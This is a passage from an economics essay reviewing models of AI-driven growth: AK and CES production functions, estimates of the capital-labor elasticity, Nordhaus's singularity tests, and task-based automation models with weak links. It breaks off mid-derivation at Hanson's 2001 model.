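When A is constant, an owner's stock of machines grows each year at a rate of A − δ minus the share of the stock that the owner consumes. Owners of more productive machines would therefore have to consume a larger share of their wealth to stop growth. With 6% depreciation, that share is 19% a year if A is 0.25 and 44% if A is 0.5.

In the long run, average saving habits matter less than whether some owners, even a few, keep reinvesting across generations. Suppose retirees own 99% of the machines and keep their total constant, while a few families own the other 1% and consume little enough for their holdings to grow by 10% a year. The families own as much as the retirees in a little under 50 years, and from then on most of the economy's capital is growing.

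Current saving behavior also suggests growth. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Andrew Berg and colleagues showing that people who live mainly on capital income save a larger share of their income than wage earners do, whereas the stagnation models assume the opposite.

Gasteiger and Prettner also tried adding bequests and reported that stagnation persists, but that result depends on how productive they assumed capital to be. With their numbers, a unit of capital invested for 25 years returns only 0.53 units, a loss of about 2.5% a year. Few people would expect so low a return from machines that can do all work. In the version where people enjoy giving and pass on 37.5% of their wages and inherited wealth, the same equations produce permanent growth if the return exceeds about 4% a year. In the version where parents care about their children's welfare as much as their own, a return of just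 over 2% is enough. Stagnation occurs at every rate of return only in the version without bequests.

In the long run, a unit of savings in Sachs and Kotlikoff's example returns about 20 units a generation later. If the old invested slightly more than 5% of their income for their heirs instead of consuming all of it, capital would grow forever.

Companies that reinvest their profits can sustain growth only if some shareholders keep their shares and pass them on, or if an institution such as a foundation owns the shares. Otherwise, in an overlapping-generations economy, retired shareholders sell their shares to the young, who can pay only out of wages. If the shares are worth as much as the companies' machines, the young can't afford to buy them as the stock of machines keeps growing.

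Governments could also raise the incomes of the young. Sachs and colleagues simulate an economy in which robots become 60% more productive and the government taxes the capital income of the old at about 70%. The revenue replaces the wages the young lost, and every generation ends up better off than if robots had never improved. Capital still levels off because the payment to the young is fixed, and so is the amount they save. If the payment rose with machine income, their savings could rise too.

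Gasteiger and Prettner find that taxing robots and giving the revenue to workers can raise output and welfare but can't start lasting growth. In their simulation, the best tax rate is 55%, which improves welfare by less than 0.1% of output. The gain is small because robots make up less than 0.5% of the capital in that economy, which leaves little to tax. Gasteiger and Prettner add that if only one country imposed the tax, its robots might move abroad.

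Sachs and Kotlikoff prefer public ownership. In their model, the government takes about a fifth of the machines from the old when productivity jumps. It uses the income from these machines to replace them as they wear out and gives the rest to the young, who receive about two and a half times their wage. Every generation gains, including the one that lost the machines. Because the government keeps its holding constant, living standards again rise only once. A public fund that reinvested more of its income could keep capital growing, since it would not have to spend its savings on retirement, but in this economy it would have to pay for training as well as machines.

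## Machines that replace workers imperfectly: the elasticity of substitution

In the AK model, capital and labor are perfect substitutes, so the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is infinite. But growth can last without new technology at any σ above 1, if machines can produce enough when there are hardly any workers per machine.

### A floor under output per machine

With a weight a on capital, the CES function is

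Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Dividing by K gives output per unit of capital:

Y/K = [a + (1 − a)(L/K)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If the workforce is fixed and capital keeps growing, L/K shrinks toward zero. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so the second term also shrinks toward zero, and output per unit of capital falls toward a^(1/ρ) but never below it. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so (L/K)^ρ grows without limit, and the negative exponent outside the bracket makes output per unit of capital fall toward zero. It also falls toward zero in the Cobb-Douglas case, where σ is 1.

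The floor a^(1/ρ) has the same role as A in the AK model. Capital grows forever if

s × floor > δ

and its growth rate falls toward s × floor − δ. If the floor is below δ/s, capital eventually stops growing, as in the Solow model.

Solow's 1956 example with σ = 2 contained this condition. The floor in that example is a², and capital per worker grows forever if sa² exceeds the growth rate of the workforce. John Pitchford extended the result to other values of σ in 1960. In 1989 Olivier de La Grandville proposed comparing economies that start from the same point and differ only in σ. Getting realistic numbers requires this step, because changing σ while a stays fixed also changes the economy's current output.

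### Today's machines fall short

Under competition, capital's share of income is a(K/Y)^ρ. Suppose this share is one third and the capital stock is worth three years of output, which is roughly true of rich countries today. Solving for a gives

floor = ⅓ × (⅓)^(σ/(σ − 1))

The first figure of one third is today's output per unit of capital, and the second is capital's share. The table shows how output per unit of capital falls as an economy with a fixed workforce accumulates more capital.

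| σ | Today | 10 times the capital | 100 times | 1,000 times | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.072 | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.333 | 0.081 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.099 | 0.053 | 0.042 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.119 | 0.090 | 0.085 | 0.084 |
| infinite | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0.113 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

If people save 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, δ/s is 0.25. Every floor in the table is below that, even the one for perfect substitutes, so growth can last only if people save more or machines become more productive. The next table shows how large either change would have to be.

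| σ | Saving rate needed with today's machines | Rise in capital productivity needed at 20% saving | Years this takes at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | impossible | 182 times | 260 |
| 2 | impossible | 6.75 times | 95 |
| 5 | 59% | 3 times | 54 |
| infinite | 45% | 2.25 times | 41 |

A σ above 1 is necessary for endless growth without new technology, but it is far from sufficient. Even an economy that invested its entire output would need a σ above about 2.4. At today's saving rate and with today's technology, σ makes little difference. Output would stop growing at 15% above its present level if σ were 1, 17% if it were 2 and 20% if it were infinite.

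In these figures, σ varies while the productivity of machines stays fixed. A real robot that could do most jobs would probably change both, since it could work at night and might cost much less than the person it replaced. The fast AK economy, which grew at 19% a year, had a capital productivity of 0.5, more than four times the highest floor here.

If machines keep improving, the floor rises in proportion and eventually passes δ/s for any σ above 1. From then on growth accelerates, as in the AK model with rising A. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a draft of a paper published in 2021, simulates an economy with a σ of only 1.25 and a fixed workforce. Capital becomes 10% more productive every year, a pace he chose with computers in mind. Little appears to happen for decades, but after about 70 years growth exceeds the range of his chart. At 10% a year, the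 182-fold improvement in the table takes 52 years, so the floor implies a long delay like the one he finds.

### Why wages rise

In the AK model, workers gain nothing from more machines, but that result holds only when σ is infinite. In the CES function, one more worker adds (1 − a)(Y/L)^(1/σ) to output, so wages grow 1/σ times as fast as output per worker. The next table shows what happens when output grows a hundredfold, with the same workforce and no change in workers' own productivity.

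| σ | Wages | Labor share (now 67%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 40 times today's | 27% |
| 2 | 10 times | 6.7% |
| 5 | 2.5 times | 1.7% |
| infinite | unchanged | 0.7% |

With a finite σ, people remain relatively better than machines at some things. As machines multiply, those things become scarcer compared with everything else, and their price rises. Trammell and Korinek compare the machines to immigrants, who in this case have different skills from the natives. Natives in the occupations where immigrants are strongest may earn less, but natives' total wages rise. In Nordhaus's simulation, wages are growing by 200% a year by year 80, although capital receives nearly all income.

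*Computer Technology, Human Labor, and Long-Run Economic Growth*, a report posted on the Russell Sage Foundation's website, models capital that gradually acquires human skills. When workers have fixed differences in skill, average wages still grow, but inequality between types of workers increases greatly, so the rising average can hide large losses for some workers.

Wages can also fall if better robots draw capital away from the equipment workers use, as in the model by Sachs and colleagues. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with a capital exponent of one third, workers' own technology must improve more than half as fast as the robots to prevent this. The CES function leaves this effect out because all its capital works alongside people.

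### Estimates of σ

Economists estimate σ by comparing changes in wages and the cost of capital with changes in how much capital firms use per worker. Technology changes at the same time as prices, so it is hard to tell which of the two caused firms to buy machines.

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity from 121 studies. When each study counts equally, the average is 0.9, close enough to 1 to make the Cobb-Douglas function look reasonable. But the less precise estimates tended to be larger. Precision should be unrelated to size, so the pattern probably arises because researchers and journals prefer large, statistically significant results. Correcting for this bias lowers the average to 0.5.

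Gechert and colleagues then recorded 71 features of the data and methods behind each estimate and calculated the elasticity that a well-designed study would find. They favored studies that compare industries instead of countries and that use data on how firms respond to the cost of capital. The result is 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches 0.6. They acknowledge that views about the best method differ, but these two preferences are enough to produce the 0.3 figure.

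At today's capital share, an unlimited number of today's machines would raise output by only 19% if σ is 0.3, and by 84% if it is 0.6. On these estimates, the supply of labor tightly limits how much the present economy can produce.

Some well-known estimates are higher. In 2014, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated σ at about 1.25 by comparing how fast machines had become cheaper and how far the labor share had fallen in different countries. Gechert and colleagues found that this kind of cross-country comparison produces high estimates. They also cite Andrew Glover and Jacob Short, who attribute the 1.25 to biases in the estimation.

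Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* suggested a σ between 1.3 and 1.6. Piketty observed that wealth had risen relative to income in rich countries while the return on it had fallen only a little, so capital's share of income rose. All else equal, this can happen only when σ is above 1. A defense of Piketty in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* points out that the profit rate stayed near 5% a year while the capital-output ratio varied widely, and that few of his critics offer another explanation.

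Rognlie (2014), in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, argues that Piketty's inference assumes a constant real price of capital, but much of the increase in wealth came from rising prices, not from more capital. Semieniuk (2017), in *Piketty's Elasticity of Substitution*, makes the related objection that Piketty measured wealth instead of productive capital. For example, if the price of a house doubles, its owner is richer, but the house provides no more shelter.

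Rognlie also distinguishes gross from net elasticities. Piketty's argument concerns income after depreciation, whereas most studies estimate σ before depreciation. As capital accumulates, its gross return falls but depreciation per machine does not, so the net return falls by a larger percentage. With the capital share, capital stock and depreciation rate used here, the net elasticity is about 0.65 times the gross one. A gross σ of 1.25 then corresponds to a net σ of 0.81, and the gross σ would have to exceed about 1.55 for net capital income to grow faster than wages.

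Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read* (2014) quotes Nick Bunker on Karabarbounis and Neiman's answer to this. They argue that if capital's share rises because a new technology makes capital cheaper, gross and net labor shares move in the same direction. That answer matters for automation, which would make capital cheaper as well as more plentiful, but it doesn't defend a forecast based on saving alone.

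### Machines that don't exist yet

All these estimates come from economies where machines needed people. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They expect AI and robots to raise σ above 1, after which capital's share of income would approach 100%.

There is evidence about the past besides estimates of σ. Countries at the technological frontier with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, the opposite of what we would expect if σ were high. Inventors also work mostly on saving labor. In an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots, they would concentrate on robots instead, because making the robots 1% better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% better.

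They also argue that growth would already have accelerated if capital could replace labor so easily. This argument is strong against a high σ combined with productive machines, but much weaker against a σ just above 1. When σ is 1.25, the floor is so low that capital productivity could rise a hundredfold without starting capital-driven growth.

Past estimates of σ may be a poor guide to its future value. In the model of robot adoption where robots are at first too expensive, production is Cobb-Douglas before the first robot, and an economist would measure a σ of 1. Once robots are worth building, capital and labor become perfect substitutes. An economist couldn't predict this change from the earlier data, however good the data were. Past estimates therefore can't rule out a higher σ later, but they also provide no evidence that one is near.

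A high σ also depends on what people want to buy. In the podcast conversation *What remains scarce after AGI*, Imas and Trammell (2026) discuss services whose buyers value the presence of a person. Imas describes an experiment in which people paid real money for art prints. They valued a unique print much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When they learned that there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print dropped a lot, while the price of the AI print didn't change. This suggests that buyers were paying partly for a connection with the artist, though one experiment with prints is weak evidence about medicine or education.

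If people quickly get enough of everything machines make, they will spend most of their money on human services, and the labor share could stay high. Trammell thinks this is less likely because machines will also make new kinds of goods. He imagines a Mongolian economist centuries ago who expects people with plenty of horses, yogurt and yurts to spend the rest of their money on singers. People instead found many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

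Data on consumer spending are somewhat less favorable to machines. Nordhaus examined 89 categories of US consumption from 1929 to 2012 and found that those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. But telecommunications, video and other information services gained share as their prices fell.

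### Could obsolescence stop capital from growing?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies to Trammell and Patel that a σ above 1 may raise capital's share to 60% or 80% without taking it to 100%. He argues that labor's share approaches zero only if capital replaces workers perfectly or grows without limit. Unlimited growth of capital requires the condition derived above, that the saving rate times the floor exceed depreciation.

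Even with perfect substitution, labor's share of income falls to zero only if capital keeps growing, although Albrecht treats perfect substitution as a separate way to reach zero. In the example with today's machines and 20% saving, capital stops growing at 1.6 times its present level even if σ is infinite, and workers still receive 56% of income.

Albrecht's strongest point is that the rapid progress that lets AI replace workers also makes last year's equipment obsolete. He considers depreciation of 30% a year plausible for advanced AI hardware. If savers also demand a 3% return for waiting, each dollar of capital must earn 33% a year, however much capital there is. That is three times the highest floor in the table.

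But equipment becomes obsolete because a dollar buys better equipment over time. If 5 of the 30 percentage points are wear and the other 25 come from progress, new machines do a third more work per dollar each year. Starting from the floor for a σ of 2, they would earn the required 33% in less than eight years. Obsolescence could delay capital-driven growth but couldn't prevent it for long while progress in all the necessary machines continued at that pace. If progress stopped, the losses from obsolescence would stop too, and the economy would have to rely on whatever floor it had reached.

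The two sides also disagree about taxes. Trammell and Patel propose a progressive global tax on capital and accept that it would slow growth by reducing saving. Albrecht objects that workers would bear the cost. If savers insist on a given return after tax, they accumulate less capital, and wages fall. This objection applies only while σ is finite and wages depend on the amount of capital, which they don't in the AK model.

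### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether an economy is approaching capital-driven growth, which he called a singularity. He dated the singularity from the year when growth passes 20%. He applied the tests to US data that mostly end between 2012 and 2015.

| Test | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | Ambiguous | Near 1 for all capital; above 1 for information capital, but perhaps not for equipment since 2000 |
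| Accelerating productivity | Negative | Growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1% a year in 2000–14 |
| Rising capital share | Positive | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Negative | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Rising share of information capital | Positive | Mostly software and other intellectual property |
| Productivity gains hidden by poor measurement | Negative | No broad acceleration in industries that use information technology |

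In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. At the pace he observed, the United States would reach that share around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach the same share of the capital stock.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of the tests and adds others, for a total of 12 indicators. On 1 July 2026 it rated the evidence for a transformation as strong on two indicators (capital's share of income, and software and research as a share of business capital), mild on four and neutral on six. It concluded that there was no decisive evidence.

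Both ratings partly reflect the lab's method, which compares recent data with a range centered on each indicator's 2010 trend level. An indicator can therefore count as strong evidence just by continuing an old upward trend. Both of these indicators did that, and neither shows a break that might be due to recent AI.

The lab also finds no break in productivity. Output per hour of work and total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital don't account for, are both growing at about their recent pace. A single strong quarter of output growth would not be enough to establish a break. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) fits a simple statistical model to US growth since late 2020 and finds that a quarter at an annual rate of 5% would be within the normal range, but one at 10% would be far outside it.

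The labor share has moved more. Trammell and Patel note that capital's share has recently reached 44% in US nonfarm business, though it is lower and flatter in the whole economy. Imas doubts that labor's share has really fallen, because statisticians have changed their accounting methods in recent decades.

Even a real fall in labor's share would be hard to interpret. If σ is 0.3 or 0.5, accumulating more capital should raise labor's share, so the fall must have some other cause. Gechert and colleagues list automation, offshoring, greater market concentration and an aging population among the proposed explanations. Passing Nordhaus's third test is good evidence for capital-driven growth only if the economy also passes his first.

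The lab drops his fourth test because the ratio of capital to output could rise or fall. With fixed technology, the CES model predicts that the ratio will rise, because output per machine falls toward its minimum. If machines keep improving, each will eventually produce more, and the ratio will fall.

Nordhaus's sixth test may need to be revisited. Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that official statistics understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the country. The gap could widen to 2 points by 2028. A 2-point error would hide substantial growth, but far less than the 20% Nordhaus had in mind.

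Another of the lab's indicators measures more directly whether machines can make machines. It is the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to capital instead of labor, counted across the whole supply chain. A figure of 100% would mean that the product, the machines that made it and the machines that made those all required no human work. For electronics, Trammell puts the figure at around 50%, and the lab finds it flat or falling slightly. The highest figure for any industry is also flat, and below its peak earlier this century.

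## Automation task by task

Machines take over some tasks completely and leave others to people. A supermarket with self-service tills, for example, still needs people to restock the shelves. An elasticity of substitution between capital and labor doesn't capture this, because it describes how well machines replace labor as a whole. Task models do, using two numbers: the share of tasks machines can do, and how badly the economy needs the other tasks.

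### From tasks to a production function

This line of work began with a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, presents a version in which output is a Cobb-Douglas combination of many tasks. A worker can do one unit of any task, and once the task is automated, a unit of capital can do it instead. Grouping the tasks by whether workers or machines do them gives the usual Y = AK^α L^(1−α), but α is now the share of the work that machines do. Automation raises α, and with it the long-run growth rate, g/(1 − α), where g is the rate at which technology improves. If g is 1.33% a year, raising α from one third to two thirds doubles growth from 2% to 4%.

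History doesn't fit this prediction. Machines have been taking over tasks for 200 years, yet US growth and capital's share of income were roughly stable for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested that people invent new tasks about as fast as they automate old ones. Aghion and colleagues offered another explanation, in which tasks are gross complements.

Number the tasks from 0 to 1, and let X_i be the amount done of task i. Output is then

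Y = A[∫₀¹ X_i^ρ di]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It is below 1, so ρ is negative. Machines do a share b of the tasks. Because all tasks matter equally, the economy spreads its capital evenly over the first group, K/b for each task, and its workers evenly over the second, L/(1 − b) for each. Substituting these amounts gives

Y = A[b(K/b)^ρ + (1 − b)(L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

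With σ = 0.5 and A = 1, this becomes

Y = 1/[b²/K + (1 − b)²/L]

Automating more tasks (raising b) has two opposite effects on output. Workers concentrate on fewer tasks, so more of each gets done, but machines are spread across more tasks, so less of each gets done. Automation raises output only if there is more capital per automated task than labor per human task.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that a fixed list of tasks can describe an economy that keeps inventing jobs, because new jobs recombine small mental operations people have always performed. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for instance, consists of deciding what one wants, reading the result and trying again.

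### The ceiling

Now let capital become unlimited while b stays fixed. The term b²/K vanishes, leaving

Y = L/(1 − b)²

If machines do 90% of tasks, output can't exceed 100 times L, where L is what the workforce would produce without machines. At 99%, the ceiling is 10,000 times L. In general, the ceiling is L/(1 − b)², where b is the share of tasks machines do. One factor of 1/(1 − b) comes from putting more workers on each remaining task, ten times as many in the first case and a hundred times as many in the second. The other appears because the machine tasks are available without limit and no longer hold output back.

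For other values of σ the ceiling is L × (1/(1 − b))^(1/(1−σ)):

| Share of tasks machines do | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 L | 2.7 L | 4 L |
| 90% | 18 L | 27 L | 100 L |
| 95% | 42 L | 72 L | 400 L |
| 99% | 316 L | 720 L | 10,000 L |

Economists call the remaining human tasks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The ceiling is finite in every cell, but output can grow a great deal before reaching a ceiling of 400 times L.

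### Three paths

If automation stops short of 100% of tasks, output approaches a ceiling and then rises only as fast as people get better at the tasks they still do.

Aghion and colleagues show that growth can continue at a steady rate if machines take over a constant fraction m of the remaining tasks each year. The ceiling on output then rises at a rate of m/(1 − σ), so with σ = 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining human tasks a year produces 2% growth. Suppose people save 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and a unit of capital does one unit of a task. Capital grows at 2% a year when the ratio of output to capital, Y/K, is (0.02 + 0.05)/0.2, or 0.35. With σ = 0.5, capital's share of income is also 35% once machines do nearly everything. Workers keep the other 65% even as their share of tasks approaches zero, because automated tasks become cheap.

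On this path, automating 7.5% of the remaining tasks a year would require 15% growth, the most that a 20% saving rate can finance. If automation goes faster than that, the economy can't build machines quickly enough to use it.

On the third path, machines can eventually do every task. The production function becomes linear in capital, as in the AK model, and growth settles at sA − δ, or accelerates if the machines keep improving.

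### When workers stop being scarce

Wages can collapse well before machines can do every task. Korinek and Suh show that beyond a threshold, capital and labor are perfect substitutes at the margin, even though some tasks still need people.

In their model, people and machines are equally good at any task a machine can do. An economy with K units of capital and L workers would like to divide K + L evenly over all tasks. The human tasks then need (1 − b)(K + L) workers, and if the workforce is at least that large, the leftover workers do machine tasks. This happens when

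b ≥ K/(K + L)

Past the threshold, output is A(K + L), so a worker adds as much output as a machine and earns the same. The next table shows an economy with nine units of capital, one unit of labor, A = 1 and σ = 0.5.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
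| 95% | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Automation raises wages at first, because workers move to scarcer tasks and have more machine output to work with. Later it makes workers plentiful, which lowers wages, and when 90% of tasks are automated the wage is back where it started. More capital would raise K/(K + L) and therefore this threshold, so wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to saving.

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that available computing power grows exponentially. If each tenfold increase automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks, the economy follows the steady path of Aghion and colleagues. In the simulation of this case, output and wages both rise at about the pace of the past century. If human tasks instead have a maximum complexity, because a brain can do only so much computing, machines can do every task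 by a finite date. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation in 20 years and in five. Growth is about ten times as fast as on the steady path, most clearly in the five-year case, and wages collapse as full automation approaches.

Their fourth scenario is a burst of automation, for instance of office work, followed by gradual automation of harder tasks. Wages collapse after the burst, then recover and rise with output once enough capital has accumulated to make workers scarce relative to capital again. A society could also keep workers scarce by reserving some jobs for people, such as judge and priest. With enough of these jobs, wages keep growing even when machines could do all work.

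### How much automation has contributed so far

The steady path resembles past growth, but that doesn't show that automation caused past growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to measure automation's contribution with data on US private business from 1950 to 2023, on agriculture, and on four other industries since 1987. They warn in their March 2026 draft that the numbers may change, and they issued a new version on 23 November.

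No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used an AI research tool to list essential tasks in each sector and judge, for each decade, how far machines had taken them over. By this count, machines did about a third of private-business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

Switching a task to a machine adds almost nothing by itself. A shop replaces a cashier when a machine can do the work for the same price, say $20 an hour, so it saves nothing at first. But machines improve faster than people, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year on average in private business, so after ten years the machine does the same work for about $14. The gains from automation come from this faster improvement, which applies to more of the economy as more tasks are automated.

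Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks after 1950. With σ = 0.3, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would not have occurred. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, and capital's share of income would have dropped to almost zero instead of reaching 42%.

The estimate is sensitive to both of its uncertain inputs. With σ at 0.1 the loss is 57%, and with σ at 0.5 it is 134%, which means productivity would have fallen. The count of tasks matters more. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as the AI tool judged, the measured lead of machines over people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, leaving little support for the argument.

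Complementarity has better support. Studies put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor below 1. The elasticity between tasks should be even lower, because firms can also substitute capital for labor by reassigning tasks. The share of US business income paid for the use of computers also fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, while computing power grew enormously. We would expect this if computers are useful but can't replace other inputs.

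### How slowly the links give way

When tasks are complements, even very capable machines can raise output only modestly. Software makes up about 2% of US output. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI made software free and unlimited, output would rise by about 2% with σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% with σ = 0.3. If machines did all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of output, output would rise by less than a fifth with σ = 0.3.

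These calculations assume that workers don't change jobs. But cognitive workers would be half the workforce in that example, and they would look for other work. If all of them moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be 48%, even without more machines.

Jones and Tonetti simulate a future economy in which people fund more research as they get richer, and that research improves the machines. In one version, machines keep their 3.6-point lead over people. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. In the other version, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which gives them a 9.5-point lead. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

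In the slides of a May 2026 talk, Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth in the fast version reaches 13% instead of 10%, while the slow version hardly changes. These revisions are small compared with the gap between the two versions. The fast version starts at about twice the growth rate the United States has had, so it requires growth to have already risen well above its past rate.

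Tasks that always need people explain little of the slow growth. In the slow version, Jones and Tonetti compare an economy where 3% of tasks always need people with one where machines eventually do everything, and the two are indistinguishable for 75 years. Growth is slow mainly because automating the tasks that machines can learn takes time.

Critics mostly attack this point. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. It expects robots as capable as a typical person around 2030, whereas Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from data that end between 2017 and 2023. If that argument about σ is right, the disagreement is almost entirely about timing. However, the evidence it gives is mostly about cognitive tasks, and it has to assume that physical ones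 will follow.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the model improve machines at every task at once, while real inventors would focus on the bottlenecks, where improvements are most profitable. This seems right, and this focus would speed up the later stages most. Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" that people can build out of output. In a task model, however, these are another kind of capital, and they help with weak links only if they can do tasks that other machines can't.

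Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are growing extremely fast but consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is more reasonable. Jones likewise argues that growth accelerates only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

Weak links also make failures damaging. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, quotes two of Jones and Tonetti's results for tasks worth 1% of output. Making these tasks ten times as productive raises output by less than 1%, while making them a tenth as productive cuts it by 68%. The 68% loss fits σ = 0.2. With σ = 0.3 the loss would be 39%, so the damage from a failure is very sensitive to σ.

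### Which tasks are really links

Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and playing professional sports. Their production function treats all of this work as essential, but a country without professional sports could still build factories and power stations.

In a 2025 paper on growth after AI can do all valuable work, Pascual Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which is everything else. He argues that as computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but their wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace them, and labor's share of income goes to zero. On this view, the number of tasks people still do matters less than whether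 the production of machines depends on any of them.

Machines may also learn the remaining tasks through use. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), data make machines better at the tasks they already do and extend automation to new ones. Automation either stops partway or eventually covers every task, depending on conditions the paper derives. Even in the second case, the last stage is slow, because the share of tasks left to people falls as a power of time instead of exponentially. If that share is proportional to 1/t, for example, each halving takes twice as long as the one before.

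When Farboodi and colleagues also let capital accumulate, growth becomes explosive but wages stagnate in the long run. A simplified version of the loop shows how output can become infinite at a finite date. Suppose machines do practically everything and their productivity rises with a power θ of the data stock D, so that output is Y = D^θ K, where K is capital. Production generates data, and investment turns output into capital. If depreciation is negligible, D and K eventually grow in proportion, and dK/dt is proportional to K^(1+θ), the equation for hyperbolic growth. With θ = 0.1 and initial growth of 20% a year, output becomes infinite after 50 years. Wages can stagnate throughout if the economy stays past Korinek and Suh's threshold.

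### What the last 5% does

How much would a small amount of essential human work slow an economy that had automated everything else? Suppose that in the earlier fast AK economy, where A and s are both 0.5, 5% of tasks always need people, any worker can do them, and σ is 0.5.

| Year | Output, machines can do everything | Output, 5% of tasks need people | Growth in that year with the 5% | Wage with the 5% |
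|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 23% | 1 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 20% | 1 |
| 20 | 54 | 46 | 14% | 12 |
| 30 | 362 | 117 | 5.4% | 77 |
| 40 | 2,420 | 162 | 1.9% | 148 |
| 50 | 16,200 | 184 | 0.8% | 191 |

For almost 13 years, the 5% of tasks that only people can do make no difference. The economy has more workers than those tasks need, and the rest work alongside the machines and are paid what a machine costs to rent for the same work. Capital then reaches 19 times the workforce, which is Korinek and Suh's threshold for b = 0.95, and labor becomes scarce. Growth stays above 10% until year 24 and then fades, while wages rise sharply. In the long run, output levels off at about 209 times its starting level.

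A lower σ doesn't change the first 13 years, because the threshold doesn't depend on σ. With σ = 0.3, growth drops below 10% after about 18 years, and output levels off at 48 times its starting level.

These results depend heavily on workers being able to move. If only the 5% of workers who already did those tasks could ever do them, the ceiling with σ = 0.3 would be 2.4 times initial output instead of 48. Jones and Tonetti's own formula for the gain from automating 95% of tasks, 20^(σ/(1−σ)), likewise leaves workers in place and gives 3.6. Letting them all move multiplies it by 20. (Their simulations do allow workers to move.)

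Today's economy has less room to grow than the one in this example, because machines already do many of the tasks. By Jones and Tonetti's figures for 2023, people do 19% of tasks and receive 58% of income. If machines took over all but 5% of tasks and became unlimited, each remaining task would get 3.8 times as many workers, and with σ = 0.3 output could reach 8.5 times its present level. If displaced workers couldn't move to the remaining tasks, output would reach only 2.2 times its present level. An economy growing at 10% a year would reach the higher limit in about 21 years, and one growing at 20% would reach it in about 11.

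Growth could not stay rapid forever if machines never learned the last 5% of tasks. It could still be rapid for a decade or two, provided machines learned the other tasks quickly and displaced workers could retrain. By the time the last tasks seriously constrained growth, wages for them would be many times today's, and anyone who automated even one could make a fortune.

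## Land and other inputs that cannot be reproduced: Hanson's model and its successors

Land could limit growth even if no task needed a person. Machines can build more machines, but factories take up land, and machines can't add to the Earth's surface. The AK model leaves out this limit because in it, doubling the number of machines always doubles output. An early model of full automation dropped that assumption and still produced very fast growth.

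### Hanson's calculation

In 2001, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, used this production function:

Y = A L^0.25 K^0.5 M^0.02

M is ordinary computers, which help workers without replacing them, and K is all other capital, including people's education. Labor L can come from people or from computers intelligent enough to do a person's job. At first such computers cost too much, so nobody buys them.

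On a steady path, ordinary capital grows at the same rate as output, g. Investors also spend a constant share of output on computers. If the price of computers falls at a rate p, their number therefore grows at g + p. Adding up what each input contributes to growth gives

g = g_A + h g_H + k g + m(g + p)

and solving for g gives

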